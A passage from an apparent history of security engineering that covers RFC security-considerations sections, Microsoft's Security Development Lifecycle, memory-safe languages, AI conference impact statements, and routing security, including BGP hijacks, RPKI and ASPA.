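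Bellovin asked who should do the work but had no good answer. Other protocol designers often had "neither the time nor the interest nor the training". The IETF's security specialists might be busy or not care about a given protocol, and nobody could order volunteers to help. The steering group that approves standards could write security into each working group's charter, a kind of contract about what the group will produce. But Bellovin was unsure whether the steering group could impose new duties on groups already at work, and some protocols would have needed fundamental changes after years of revision.

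The participants decided that every RFC must address security anyway. Authors were to list the threats to their protocol and sort them into those the protocol dealt with itself, those it relied on something else to deal with, those that were irrelevant, and those it left unaddressed. If a threat was left unaddressed, they had to warn people not to use the protocol where that attack was likely. Bellovin wanted authors to work out what a capable attacker could do, since a list of past break-ins proves only that attacks exist.

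This gave the work to the people whom Bellovin had just described as too busy and untrained for it. To help them, the participants planned a classification of attacks and a list of common programming mistakes. They also named some "core" mechanisms that designers should prefer. The basic one for protecting traffic between two computers was IPsec, which encrypts and authenticates individual packets. In the same document, Bellovin warned that IPsec could not solve the whole security problem, although people expected it to.

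### The compulsory section

RFC authors already had to write about security. *Thou Shalt Discuss Security* (Whitaker, Prasad and colleagues, 2019) reports that the first RFC with a "Security Considerations" section appeared in 1990, and that the section consisted of one sentence: "Security issues are not discussed in this memo." In October 1993 the editor of the series made the section compulsory, but the one-sentence instruction did not explain what it should contain. Authors could comply by copying the 1990 sentence, and one aim of the 1997 workshop was to stop them from doing so.

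Detailed instructions came in July 2003, ten years after the rule. Rescorla and Korver (2003), in *Guidelines for Writing RFC Text on Security Considerations*, published as RFC 3552, called the existing security sections "relatively weak". Much of their text, which runs to more than forty pages, teaches security to designers who had never taken a course in it. They told RFC authors to assume that an attacker controls almost the whole network but has not broken into the computers at either end. Authors also had to consider use across the global Internet without firewalls, because protocols designed for closed networks often end up there.

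Under these rules, authors must state which attacks are out of scope and why, which attacks the protocol prevents, and which still work against it. They must consider at least eavesdropping, replay (sending a copied message again), the insertion, deletion or modification of messages, and man-in-the-middle attacks, in which an attacker sits between two parties and impersonates each to the other. They must also identify possible denial-of-service attacks, and they should describe the risk that remains once the defences are in place.

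Many drafts then gave a new stock answer, in effect "just use IPsec", which Bellovin (2009) complained about in *Guidelines for Specifying the Use of IPsec Version 2* (RFC 5406). If most of a protocol's users did not have IPsec, this amounted to telling them to turn security off. Even where IPsec was available, an application usually had no way to request it or to find out whether it was on. The designers of one protocol, which lets a computer find its neighbours on a local network, specified IPsec, but this was impossible to follow because the computers could not exchange keys automatically until they had found each other.

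Bellovin therefore required authors who relied on IPsec to specify which traffic it should protect, how the computers would get their keys and identify each other, and whether the products likely to be used supported all this. Few designers could have answered these questions without help. The stock answer was bad but predictable, because specialists at the 1997 workshop had told non-specialists to prefer IPsec.

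### A good section and a poor one

Rescorla and Korver singled out one existing section as "quite good". It is from *SMTP Service Extension for Secure SMTP over Transport Layer Security* (Hoffman, 2002), which describes a way for mail servers to encrypt the messages they pass to one another. One server announces that it can use TLS, and the other may then ask to start it.

*Network Management Datastore Architecture (NMDA)* (Bjorklund, 2018), a standard for how network devices organise their settings, has a much weaker security section. Under the standard, a device keeps the settings its operator asked for in one store and those in use in another. Bjorklund wrote that the architecture "has no security impact on the Internet".

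| What authors should cover under RFC 3552 | Hoffman, encrypted mail delivery | Bjorklund, device settings |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks out of scope, and why | TLS between two servers does not protect a message on its whole journey or prove who wrote it | None, because the architecture supposedly has no impact |
| Attacks that can succeed | An attacker deletes the server's offer of TLS, so the message goes unencrypted | None, except that data about where a setting came from may hint at which protocols are running |
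| Defences | Operators must be able to require TLS for chosen servers | Only people allowed to read the settings can see that data |
| Denial of service | Not discussed | Not discussed |
| Remaining risk | If TLS fails, the sender must choose between sending unencrypted, waiting and giving up | Administrators should consider how sensitive the data is |

Hoffman's section is useful because an engineer can act on it. Someone who runs a hospital's mail server can learn from it that an attacker can silently switch off the encryption, and which setting prevents this. But the section doesn't cover denial of service, which later requirements included.

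The same omission mattered for Bjorklund's standard. Whitaker and colleagues report that other researchers found a denial-of-service attack that was possible because the standard did not specify who should clear old traffic rules from the store of settings in a network's central controller. The IETF's review record, *Network Management Datastore Architecture (NMDA)*, shows that before publication a reviewer asked why at least some of the usual security text did not apply, and formally objected. The reviewer withdrew the objection after the authors explained their reasoning and agreed to small changes. Their position seemed reasonable, since they were describing an architecture and not a protocol that sends messages. The flaw was a task left unassigned, which is hard to notice when nobody is looking for an attack.

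Another of Rescorla and Korver's examples shows how much judgement a good section can take. It concerns a protocol that lets a spare router take over when the main one fails. The original specification included several ways for the routers to authenticate one another, but Rescorla and Korver concluded that authentication was a bad idea here. An attacker on the same local network could do similar damage by other means, and if an engineer gave two routers different passwords by mistake, they would ignore each other and both try to take charge. A designer who had only learned to add security wherever possible would have made the network less reliable for almost no gain.

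### What the rule changed

Whitaker and colleagues measured the effect of these instructions on 8,437 RFCs from a 49-year period. They compared RFCs published before the 1993 rule, between the rule and the 2003 guidelines, and after the guidelines.

| | Before the 1993 rule | 1993–2003 | After the 2003 guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|
| RFCs with a security section | 27% | 94% | 99% |
| Average length of the section, in words | 39 | 170 | 324 |
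| Average number of topics mentioned, out of ten | 0.09 | 0.68 | 1.3 |

The sections clearly became longer and more common, but the instructions may not have caused this. The share of RFCs with a section rose above 90 per cent in the year before the rule, so authors may have already formed the habit, or they may have known that the rule was coming. There was also no comparison group, and over the same period the Internet became a commercial network with many more attackers, which would have given authors a reason to write more about security anyway.

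The evidence on quality is weaker still. The researchers counted topics by searching each section for keywords, mostly taken from the 2003 guidelines. Even after the guidelines came out, the average section mentioned little more than one topic in ten. Some protocols need only a short section, so a low score is not always a failure. But Bjorklund's section was about average length and still scored zero on topics, so length is a poor guide to whether a section's authors have thought about attacks.

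Whitaker and colleagues also trained a program to find paragraphs about security anywhere in an RFC. It labelled 82 per cent of test paragraphs correctly, but about 78 per cent of the test paragraphs were not about security, so a program that labelled every paragraph that way would have been right nearly as often. It missed 44 per cent of the paragraphs that were about security. The finding that text about security grew throughout the documents is therefore less reliable than the simple word counts. The researchers acknowledged that they could not show whether better security sections lead to safer products, and thought this might be impossible to measure.

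The security sections are still worth keeping, because even a mediocre one gives the next specialist a place to start. The standards body for mobile phones had no rule requiring such sections, and researchers who analysed the 5G login protocol had to read hundreds of pages of standards just to work out what security it was meant to provide. They counted a short statement of those goals as one of their contributions.

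Keeping the guidelines current has proved difficult. *Guidelines for Writing RFC Text on Security Considerations* (Nir and Westerlund, 2016), a draft replacement, repeated the words "relatively weak" and expired in 2017. *Analyzing Security Considerations* (Mills and McFadden, 2020) counted the words in security sections published from 2003 to 2019 and found no major change in the language, although attackers had changed a great deal. Word counts can't show whether a section was thoughtful or copied. *Textual Analysis Methodology for Security Considerations Sections* (McFadden and Mills, 2020) proposed a fuller study that would read and group the sections, but the proposal expired in 2021.

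### Microsoft changes the process

Microsoft, unlike the IETF, could order its engineers to take part. It also had a strong commercial reason to do so. In late 2001, researchers found a major vulnerability in Windows XP, which had been released only months earlier, and Route Fifty's *When software development produces a lemon, make lemonade* (2014) describes growing anger among customers at the time. In January 2002 Bill Gates, then the company's chairman, told staff in a memo to put security ahead of new features.

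Most of Microsoft's developers took a month-long course in secure programming that year, during which work on Windows Server 2003 nearly stopped. Enterprise Systems Journal's *Nearly one year later trustworthy computing a work in progress* (2003) called the wider initiative "a public relations mea culpa". But Microsoft then turned the one-off effort into a routine, the Security Development Lifecycle, launched in July 2004 according to its *A Decade of SDL*. By March 2005 the routine was mandatory for about 90 per cent of the products the company shipped, eWeek reported.

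The routine begins at the design stage, when designers make a threat model by drawing how data moves through the program and asking what an attacker could do at each point. For a program that prints documents over a network, they might ask whether a stranger could pose as an employee, read someone else's document or jam the printer with requests. While programmers write the code, tools scan it for known kinds of mistake. The team then pauses new features to review and test only for security. Microsoft's *The Trustworthy Computing Security Development Lifecycle* adds a last step, in which a team independent of the developers must review the product before its release.

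So Microsoft divided the work between ordinary developers, who did most of it with training and tools, and specialists, who decided whether it was good enough. The IETF has reviewers too, but they are volunteers who read a document, while Microsoft's could examine the program and delay a product the company wanted to sell.

Microsoft reported that Windows Server 2003 had 63 per cent fewer critical or important vulnerabilities in its first year than Windows 2000 did. The company had an interest in the result and rated the severity of the flaws itself. The newer system also came with more of its optional features switched off, which reduces the number of flaws that matter without improving the programming. But more people were looking for flaws in 2003 than in 2000, which should have raised the number. The process probably helped a good deal, but one comparison between two products can't show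 how much.

Microsoft's security course, tools and review did not catch every flaw. In July 2003, three months after releasing Windows Server 2003, Microsoft had to repair a buffer overflow that the new system shared with older versions of Windows. The 1988 worm had exploited the same kind of mistake. In August, the Blaster worm used the flaw to attack the older versions.

### Memory-safe languages change the tools

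A buffer overflow is one kind of memory error, a mistake that lets a program read or write memory it should not. Matt Miller of Microsoft reported in 2019 that about 70 per cent of the vulnerabilities the company had fixed each year since 2006 were memory errors. The total number of vulnerabilities might have been much higher without the training, but the training had not made memory errors rare compared with other mistakes.

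Another memory error, called use-after-free, shows why. Suppose a messaging app stores the details of a photo in a block of memory. When the user deletes the photo, the app gives the block back to the system for reuse. In the languages C and C++, another part of the app may still hold the block's address. If the app then stores an incoming message in that block, this part will treat the sender's data as the details of the photo. If those details included the location of the next piece of code to run, the sender may be able to choose what the phone does. The two parts of the app may be thousands of lines apart, and each looks correct on its own, so a careful programmer can easily miss the mistake.

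Rust, a language that Mozilla developed and released in its first stable version in 2015, rules this out by giving every piece of data one owner. The program frees the memory when the owner goes out of use. Other parts of the program may borrow the data, which means holding its address for a time. If $L(o)$ is the stretch of the program in which the owner $o$ exists, and $L(b)$ the stretch in which a borrower $b$ may use the data, the compiler requires

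$$L(b) \subseteq L(o)$$

The compiler turns the programmer's text into a working program. In the messaging app, a borrower that could still use the photo's details after they are deleted breaks the rule, so the compiler rejects the program and points to the line at fault. The programmer does not need to know anything about attackers. Java and Kotlin instead prevent this error by keeping a block of memory for as long as any part of the program can reach it.

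Google's figures for Android are the best evidence that this works at scale. Memory errors made up 76 per cent of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019, 35 per cent in 2022, 24 per cent in 2024 and less than 20 per cent in 2025. The number of memory errors also fell, from 223 in 2019 to 85 in 2022, so the share did not shrink only because other flaws became more common.

Google did this by writing more and more of its new code in memory-safe languages, without rewriting most of its old C and C++. Most vulnerabilities are in new or recently changed code, because people gradually find and fix the flaws in older code. In 2025 Google estimated that Android's Rust code had about 0.2 memory vulnerabilities per million lines, compared with roughly 1,000 for its C and C++. The Rust figure is based on a single flaw in about five million lines, found before release, so the exact ratio is unreliable, but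 a difference that large is very unlikely to be due to chance.

That flaw was in a part of the code marked "unsafe", where Rust lets programmers take over some of the compiler's checks, usually to work with hardware or older code. The compiler also has no information about what a program is supposed to do, so it will accept a banking app that lets any customer open any other customer's statement. Deciding who should be allowed to do what still requires a threat model or a specialist.

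Memory safety is the most successful attempt so far to make security every programmer's job, largely because it requires little of them. Programming-language specialists found a rule that a machine can check, and programmers who ignore it can't finish their work. The IETF asked people with other priorities for an open-ended analysis, which is much harder, and they mostly wrote text without doing the analysis.

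### Meanwhile, a separate occupation

While the IETF and Microsoft were making security part of designers' jobs, responding to break-ins was becoming a separate career. Slayton and Clarke explain that better design would not have removed the need for this work, because large systems are too complex to be free of errors and engineers constantly introduce new ones as they add and remove parts. Buyers also cannot easily judge how secure a product is, so companies have little reason to spend heavily on secure design.

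At first, responders relied on knowing each other, which worked badly when an attack crossed several organisations. When a worm spread through a network used by NASA and others in 1989, experts at different sites analysed it separately, made small errors, and did not realise they were all looking at the same program. In 1990 CERT/CC, the centre DARPA had founded after the 1988 worm, joined with ten other teams to coordinate their work. The group became the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams, or FIRST. By September 1996 it had 59 member teams, and companies ran 39 per cent of them.

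The occupation then acquired the usual features of a profession. CERT/CC published a handbook in 1998 and sold its training materials. European teams set up a service in 2000 to check that new teams met agreed standards, and by 2006 it listed 92 teams and had accredited 48. From 2002 new European responders could take a two-day course, and the organisers added a social evening at the participants' request to help them get to know one another.

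Incident response required different skills from design. The handbook describes technical experience as desirable but rates the ability to follow procedures as far more important. Georgia Killcrece, for example, was the administrative assistant to CERT/CC's first manager before she joined the team, and later became a leader in helping other countries start their own teams.

Slayton and Clarke quote a recent guide to workforce development titled "Cybersecurity is everyone's job". They trace such efforts to the need for constant maintenance. The slogan is true in that any employee can open a malicious attachment or postpone an update. But when someone does, the company calls people whose whole job is to respond, and there are now far more of them than in 1997. Spreading some security tasks to everyone did not reduce the need for specialists, at least in incident response.

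### Impact statements at AI conferences

AI researchers have tried a compulsory section too. NeurIPS, one of the largest conferences on machine learning, required every paper submitted in 2020 to include a statement of its broader impact, covering good and bad consequences for society. The organisers would not reject a paper because of its statement alone. They also let researchers submitting theoretical papers simply write that they foresaw no such consequences.

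Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021) read a sample of 300 statements and found that they covered topics including bias, privacy, jobs and the environment. Authors differed widely in how specific they were and in how sure they were that the consequences would occur. Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2022) collected the statements from all roughly 1,900 accepted papers and compared how far authors in different fields and institutions engaged with possible harms. They concluded that the organisers should have given authors better incentives and clearer guidance. The IETF had reached a similar conclusion about its one-sentence rule, but took ten years to act on it.

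In 2021, after a single year, NeurIPS replaced the compulsory statement with a checklist, in which one question asked whether authors had discussed possible negative effects. It also gave ethics reviewers the power to recommend rejection. Liu, Nanayakkara and colleagues (2022) read 231 impact statements from that year along with the published ethics reviews, and found that some authors took responsibility for preventing harm themselves while others left it to later users or to regulators. Designers also leave responsibility to others in RFCs when they rely on a different layer for security. That can be the right decision, but only if somebody at the other layer knows about it.

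The checklist has since grown to cover reproducibility, data, safeguards against misuse and other matters. Under its 2025 instructions, NeurIPS still rejected papers submitted without the checklist, although an honest "no" to a question was not in itself a reason for rejection. At the 2024 conference, Goldberg and colleagues offered authors a language model that checked their answers against the paper. Authors tried it on 234 papers, and more than 70 per cent of those who answered a survey found it useful. But the researchers also found that authors could raise their scores by inventing justifications, so even an automated check may favour well-written answers over good research.

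Among other conferences, ICLR encourages an ethics statement but does not require one, while the main conferences on language processing require a checklist and a section on limitations. ICML has required an impact statement since 2024, but offers ready-made text for papers with nothing unusual to report. The text mentions many possible consequences, "none which we feel must be specifically highlighted here". Many authors copy it word for word, much as RFC authors once copied the sentence from 1990.

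AI authors also face a harder question than protocol designers did. Rescorla and Korver could list the attacks that every author must consider, because specialists had studied them for decades and they apply to almost any protocol. Nobody has a comparable list for the effects of a new training method on society, and AI authors usually have no background in the subject. They also tend to write the statement after the research is finished, when it is too late to change the research. About half of the RFCs that Whitaker and colleagues studied also gained most of their security text late. But an IETF draft passes through many versions, and reviewers can still insist on a different design. Release reviews inside AI companies are closer to Microsoft's process, since the reviewer can still hold back the product.

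## Which problems stayed specific to the Internet, and why?

Nobody owns the system that directs packets between companies' networks, so nobody can withdraw it until it is safe, whereas Microsoft's reviewers could hold back the company's own products. This system was the main part of what the 1994 workshop called secure network infrastructure. Most programmers never work on it, and a small group of specialists is still trying to secure it.

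The workshop had called this a straightforward task, with one reservation. Braden and colleagues thought it feasible to authenticate whoever first put a piece of routing information into the system, but wrote that what other networks did to the information afterwards, such as merging several routes into one, "requires further consideration". Engineers took about twenty years to begin deploying the feasible part, and they are still working on the rest.

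### How networks announce their addresses

The Internet consists of about 80,000 separately run networks, called autonomous systems. Each has a number, such as AS36561, which belonged to YouTube in 2008. The networks use the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to share which addresses they can reach. A network announces a block of addresses to its neighbours, and each neighbour that accepts the announcement adds its own number to the front and passes it on. These numbers form a path to the addresses. One path to YouTube from RIPE NCC, the registry that hands out addresses in Europe and the Middle East, was 3333 3356 3549 36561, which stands for RIPE NCC, two carriers and YouTube.

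BGP does not check whether the last network on a path holds the addresses it announces. CircleID's *Pakistan Hijacks YouTube* describes this as transitive trust, in which each network accepts a route from its neighbour, which accepted it from its own neighbour.

IPv4, the older and still common address format, uses 32-bit addresses, which people write as four numbers between 0 and 255. All addresses in the block 208.65.152.0/22 have the same first 22 bits. The other 10 bits can vary, so the block contains $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ addresses, from 208.65.152.0 to 208.65.155.255. The block 208.65.153.0/24 is a quarter of it, with 256 addresses.

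If a router has routes for two overlapping blocks of addresses, it sends a packet that matches both along the route with the longer prefix, meaning the smaller block, no matter who announced it. This rule lets a branch office with its own connection announce its few addresses while head office announces the whole range. But it also means that anyone who announces a small piece of somebody else's block will receive the traffic for that piece from any network that accepts the announcement.

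### Pakistan Telecom and YouTube

On Sunday 24 February 2008, Pakistan Telecom tried to block YouTube inside Pakistan by announcing part of YouTube's address range as its own. The announcement should have stayed in the country, but PCCW Global, the carrier that connected Pakistan Telecom to the rest of the world, passed it on. RIPE NCC's *YouTube Hijacking* reconstructs the next two hours from routing data.

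| Time (UTC) | Event | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Before 18:47 | YouTube announces 208.65.152.0/22 | Traffic goes to YouTube |
| 18:47 | Pakistan Telecom announces 208.65.153.0/24 | The smaller block wins, and traffic goes to Pakistan |
| 20:07 | YouTube announces 208.65.153.0/24 too | A tie, which routers settle by other rules, such as the shorter path |
| 20:18 | YouTube announces 208.65.153.0/25 and 208.65.153.128/25 | YouTube wins at every router that receives these |
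| 20:51 | Pakistan Telecom's number appears twice in its path | The longer path loses more of the ties |
| 21:01 | PCCW withdraws Pakistan Telecom's routes | The hijack ends |

All three of the YouTube website's addresses were in the captured block. The false route reached its full spread in about two minutes, while YouTube took 80 minutes to respond. Its best countermeasure was to announce two /25 blocks, but these reached only 21 of the networks that share their routing data with RIPE NCC, compared with 112 for the original /22. Many networks ignore blocks smaller than a /24 to keep their routing tables short.

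YouTube had made no mistake, and neither encryption nor better security on its own machines would have kept the site reachable. PCCW was the company best placed to prevent the hijack, since it could have checked its customer's announcement against a list of the customer's addresses. PCCW would have paid for that check, but YouTube and its viewers would have received most of the benefit.

### Signed origins and the networks that check them

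The Resource Public Key Infrastructure (RPKI), which the IETF standardised in 2012, gives networks such a list. The five regional registries that hand out addresses also issue certificates for them. The holder of a block then signs a Route Origin Authorisation (ROA), which names the block, the network allowed to announce it and the longest prefix allowed. Suppose network $a$ announces block $p$. The announcement is valid if some ROA with block $q$, maximum length $m$ and network $b$ satisfies

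$$p \subseteq q, \qquad \text{length}(p) \le m, \qquad a = b$$

If at least one ROA covers the block but none satisfies all three conditions, the announcement is invalid. If no ROA covers it, the result is "not found", and networks accept the route as before.

If YouTube had signed a Route Origin Authorization (ROA) for 208.65.152.0/22 that named its own network and set a maximum length of 22, Pakistan Telecom's announcement would have been invalid because it came from the wrong network and its prefix was too long. YouTube's own emergency announcements would also have been invalid until it signed new ROAs for them, but it would hardly have needed those announcements if other networks had rejected Pakistan Telecom's.

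*Identifying Current Barriers in RPKI Adoption* (Testart, Wolff and colleagues, 2024) reports that almost half of the announced blocks still had no RPKI coverage in 2024. By February 2026, 60.3 per cent of IPv4 routes were valid, according to APNIC's *Routing security in APAC* (2026). Other counts differ. Ipregistry's *RPKI Covers 67% of Routes* (2026) reports that Hurricane Electric, a large carrier, counted 67 per cent of all blocks as covered in July 2026. An automated count posted to RIPE's *routing-wg* mailing list in October found valid ROAs for 55 per cent of IPv4 blocks.

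Differences between countries are much larger. Kentik's *China Rolls out the ROAs* reports that China's ROA coverage rose from 4 to 81 per cent between April and July 2026, because the national registry signed ROAs for the big state carriers. South Korea's coverage was still near zero. North Korea had full coverage, but a mistake while signing its four address blocks had briefly cut off the whole country.

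Signing has no effect unless other networks reject invalid routes, and far fewer do. APNIC, the registry for Asia and the Pacific, found in the same February survey that 26.6 per cent of its measurement points were behind networks that filter out invalid routes. The share was 61.3 per cent in the North American registry's region and 13.2 per cent in APNIC's own. Servillo, Spadaccino and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond origin validation*, cite a study of more than 28,000 networks, of which 36.2 per cent did no filtering and only 12.3 per cent had full protection.

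These figures probably make the situation look worse than it is. According to SIDN's *Adoption of RPKI/ROV security protocol progressing very quickly*, all the backbone carriers and major Internet providers already filter, so a small network gets much of the protection without doing anything. Kentik's data also show that invalid routes rarely spread to more than a third of the Internet. Today Pakistan Telecom's announcement would probably cause a regional failure instead of a global one if YouTube had signed its addresses.

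The signing system also needs upkeep. Some networks run their own certificate servers instead of using a registry's, and at RIPE NCC about a third of these servers, some 125, had permanently stopped working. Every network that checks routes still wastes time trying to contact them. In May 2026 one of RIPE NCC's own certificates expired after ten years because nobody had automated its renewal, according to its engineers in RIPE's *Routing Transcript* (2026). No signed route became invalid, but the same mistake is common among people who run websites.

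### Forged paths

A ROA covers only the last number in the path, and an attacker can forge that number. In August 2022, somebody used a British hosting company's network, AS209243, to announce 44.235.216.0/24, part of a much larger Amazon block. The cryptocurrency service Celer Bridge used addresses in that /24. The attacker announced the path 209243 14618, falsely showing the route as starting at AS14618, one of Amazon's own networks. Amazon's ROAs authorised that network and allowed prefixes as long as /24, so every router that checked the announcement found it valid. Ipregistry reports that the hijack lasted about two and a half hours and that the thief took roughly $235,000.

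A stricter maximum length would have made this announcement invalid. The attacker could still have copied one of Amazon's real announcements exactly, but then the two routes would have tied, as YouTube's and Pakistan Telecom's did at 20:07.

Encryption did not protect Celer's customers either, because the thief obtained a genuine certificate for the site. To check that an applicant controls a domain name, a certificate authority contacts the server at that name, and the hijack diverted this check along with the site's other traffic. Since 2025, certificate authorities have had to repeat the check from several places on the Internet, which makes a local hijack less useful.

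The thorough remedy is for every network on a path to sign its own step. The IETF standardised this in 2017 as BGPsec, but Servillo and colleagues call it "essentially undeployed". Any network on the path that does not take part removes the signatures, so the first adopters would pay for new equipment and get almost no protection. Several earlier designs with strong guarantees failed in the same way.

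### What ASPA checks

Autonomous System Provider Authorisation (ASPA) checks less than BGPsec but is easier to introduce. It relies on the business relationships between networks. A small network pays a larger one, its provider, to carry its traffic. Two networks of similar standing may become peers, which means they agree to exchange their customers' traffic, usually for free. A sensible path goes up from customers to providers, crosses at most one link between peers, and then goes down to the destination. If a path goes down and then up again, a customer is carrying traffic between two of its providers, usually by mistake. This error, called a route leak, can overload the customer's lines or let the wrong people see the traffic, and a ROA cannot reveal it because the origin is correct.

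Under ASPA, each network signs a list of its providers. A router then examines a path of $N$ networks from both ends. Azimov, Bogomazov and colleagues (2026), in *BGP AS_PATH Verification Based on Autonomous System Provider Authorization (ASPA) Objects*, define the test, which in simplified form rejects a path when

$$u + d < N$$

Here $u$ is the number of networks, counted from the origin, that could form an unbroken climb, and $d$ is the same count from the receiving end. A count stops only where a network's signed list omits the next network, so a network without a list does not stop the count. If the route arrives from a customer or a peer, the whole path should be a climb, so the router sets $d$ to zero.

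Suppose a supermarket chain buys connections from two providers, P and Q, and accidentally passes Q a route it learned from P. The route began at a bakery, another of P's customers, so the path contains three networks: the bakery, P and the supermarket. The bakery's list includes P, but P's list does not include the supermarket. Therefore $u = 2$ and $N = 3$, and Q rejects the route.

The same test could have caught the Celer thief. If Amazon had signed a list of providers for AS14618 that left out AS209243, a checking network that received the forged path from a customer or a peer would have found $u = 1$ and $N = 2$. The thief could have inserted one of Amazon's real providers between AS209243 and AS14618, but that would have worked only if the provider had not signed a list of its own. As more networks sign lists, attackers have to forge longer paths.

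ASPA does not stop a provider from deceiving its own customers with a forged path. Azimov and colleagues think such an attack is unrealistic because the customer has a contract with the provider and can leave. ARPANET relied on much the same deterrent. ASPA also checks only the announced path, and packets may travel by a different one.

It offers the first adopters more than BGPsec does. Two networks that both sign lists and check paths will detect certain leaks between them, whatever other networks do. Servillo and colleagues cite an analysis in which adoption by well-placed networks cut the number of networks affected by leaks by up to 96 per cent.

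Adoption is recent but growing quickly. According to APNIC's *RPKI's 2025 year in review* (2026), the number of networks with a signed list rose from 87 to 556 during 2025. Hurricane Electric counted 2,229 on 26 July 2026, or 2.5 per cent of all networks. APNIC's members could not publish lists through their registry until that month. All five registries have promised to support the lists by the end of 2026, according to ARIN's *NRO RPKI Program* (2025). The rules for checking paths were still an IETF draft in August 2026, and in May the RIPE NCC engineer Tim Bruijnzeels knew of no published figures on how many networks check them.

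Some failures would still happen even if every network adopted signatures. In May 2025 a network sent out an announcement with a damaged optional field. Some routers discarded the field, some passed it on, and some cut their connections to their neighbours. Servillo and colleagues report more than 150,000 routing updates within ten seconds and disruption at Starlink and Disney, among others. Signatures would not have helped, because the announcement contained no false information about who held the addresses.

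### Forged names and forged senders

DNS has a similar history on a smaller scale. Its answers originally carried no signature, so anyone who could forge an answer could send a browser to the wrong machine. With DNSSEC, the owner of example.org signs the entries for that name, the operator of .org vouches for the owner's key, and the operators of the DNS root vouch for the key of .org. The resolver, which looks up names for users and usually belongs to their Internet provider, checks this chain.

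The DNS root has been signed since 2010. But in 2025, APNIC measured that only about a third of the world's users had resolvers that checked signatures. Only about one in twenty .com names was signed that year. In the Netherlands, more than half of .nl names are signed, largely because SIDN, which runs .nl, gave the companies that sell the names a discount for signed ones.

The owner of a domain name has two good reasons not to sign it with DNSSEC. A signing mistake can make the name unreachable for everyone whose resolver checks signatures, as happened to the messaging company Slack in 2021. Also, TLS already protects most visitors from impostors. Weak demand therefore partly explains why names go unsigned. DNSSEC may be most useful to certificate authorities, which since March 2026 have had to check DNSSEC signatures, where they exist, before issuing a certificate.

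Blocking forged sender addresses is a purer example of a defence that protects strangers. Every packet carries its sender's address, but routers need only the destination to deliver it. An attacker can therefore send a short question to thousands of public servers and give a hospital's address as the sender, so that the servers send their answers to the hospital. If each question is 60 bytes and each answer is 3,000, the hospital receives fifty times as much traffic as the attacker sent.

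The attacker's own Internet provider can easily block packets with forged sender addresses because it knows which addresses it has assigned to its customers. Networks further along the route cannot easily tell a forged address from a real one. The IETF has recommended that providers filter out forged packets since 2000. But in recent volunteer tests collected by the research group CAIDA, roughly a quarter of networks still let them out.

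Universal filtering would not end floods of traffic. The largest floods of 2025, at about 30 terabits per second, came mostly from hijacked home devices that used their real addresses. Large websites now pay companies such as Cloudflare to absorb the traffic. This protection works quite well for those who can afford it, but it gives careless networks even less reason to filter.

### The network that pays and the network that benefits

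Ross Anderson, a Cambridge computer scientist (not the Anderson who wrote the 1972 Air Force study), argued in *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001) that insecurity comes at least as much from bad incentives as from missing technology. For example, when a customer disputed a cash machine withdrawal, American banks had to prove the customer wrong, while in Britain the customer had to prove the bank wrong. British banks grew careless and suffered more fraud. Anderson also repeated the economist Hal Varian's observation that people might pay $100 to protect their own computer from viruses but not even $1 to stop it from attacking Amazon.

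A simple model shows how this can keep networks from adopting a defence that would benefit them all. Suppose there are ten equal networks. Filtering costs a network 5 a year, including staff time and the risk of blocking real traffic. Each network that filters saves every network, itself included, 1 a year. When $k$ other networks filter, a network's payoff is $k + 1 - 5$ if it filters and $k$ if it does not.

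| Other networks that filter | Payoff from filtering | Payoff from not filtering |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 9 | 5 | 9 |

A network is better off by 4 if it doesn't filter, whatever the others do. So nobody filters and everyone gets 0, although everyone would get 5 if they all filtered. Persuading a few networks to filter doesn't solve the problem, because even when nine filter, the tenth still does better by relying on them than by filtering too.

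The next table shows what some outside changes do to a network that is deciding whether to go first.

| Change | Payoff from filtering | Payoff from not filtering |
|---|---|---|
| None | −4 | 0 |
| A large buyer offers a contract worth 6, but only to networks that filter | 2 | 0 |
| Router makers ship a tested filter already switched on, which cuts the cost to 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| A regulator fines networks 5 if they do not filter | −4 | −5 |

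A company's size also affects whether it filters. If one company owns six of the ten networks, filtering on all six costs it 30 but saves it 36, because each filter saves 1 in each of its six networks. It will therefore filter without outside pressure. This may partly explain why the backbone carriers filter and small networks often do not.

The model also fits the gap between signing and filtering, because a ROA protects the addresses of the network that signs it, while a filter mostly protects other networks' addresses. But APNIC gives another reason, that operators are afraid of dropping their own customers' traffic. Filtering also benefits a network's own customers more than the model assumes, because it keeps their traffic from being misrouted. The incentives to filter are weak and its effects on traffic are uncertain, and the figures don't show how much each contributes to the gap.

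There are real cases of each kind of pressure. Indonesia went from under 1 per cent RPKI coverage in 2021 to over 90 per cent in 2026. APNIC (2026) attributes much of this rise to the national exchange, which connects nearly 800 networks, because it began to drop invalid routes. China's registry did the signing for the carriers, which worked like a default. The Dutch government, a large buyer, set its own networks a 2024 deadline for adopting RPKI. Regulation has the weakest record so far. Servillo and colleagues expect European rules such as the NIS2 directive on network security to help, but note that enforcement is uneven.

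### When a problem keeps its specialists

Routing, naming and forged senders each involve a component that many people share, no single party owns, and users can't fix at their own end. When the component fails, it harms people who had no part in the failure. If these features explain why the problems stayed specific to the Internet, similar features might predict which AI problems will keep their specialists.

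Routing has all four, and its specialists are few enough that they keep meeting each other. Job Snijders, for example, wrote the ASPA draft with five others. He also helped write a program that carries out ASPA's checks, wrote APNIC's yearly review of RPKI, and devised Peerlock, the manual arrangement by which large carriers protect one another from leaks.

Web encryption too needed a great many adopters, and it spread anyway, so the number of adopters is not the obstacle. A shop that installed a certificate protected its own customers that same day, even if no other shop did. Ross Anderson and Tyler Moore similarly observed in 2006 that companies could adopt SSH, which encrypts remote logins, one at a time for their own benefit, whereas secure versions of DNS and BGP were of little use until many others had them. A few browser makers could also press every site at once to adopt web encryption,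 but nobody is in that position for routing.

Certificate authorities are the part of Web encryption most like routing and, as we would expect from the conditions, the part that stayed with specialists. But browser makers are close to being owners of the certificate system because they can expel an authority, whereas no company can expel a careless carrier from the Internet.

The conditions don't explain every lasting specialism. Cipher design is still a specialism because it is difficult, and incident responders work even inside companies that own all their machines. A component can also be shared, ownerless and beyond the user's reach without creating a lasting specialism. Secure quality of service on the public Internet would have been all three, but nobody came to depend on reserved network capacity, so no failure could harm anyone and specialists had nothing to work on.

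## Did security research shrink, split or grow as a field?

The main security conferences grew faster in the decade after 2014 than in any earlier period, even as Web encryption and memory safety increasingly became routine engineering. This suggests that security researchers were not working through a fixed list of problems, which should have begun to run out.

### Thirteen thousand papers

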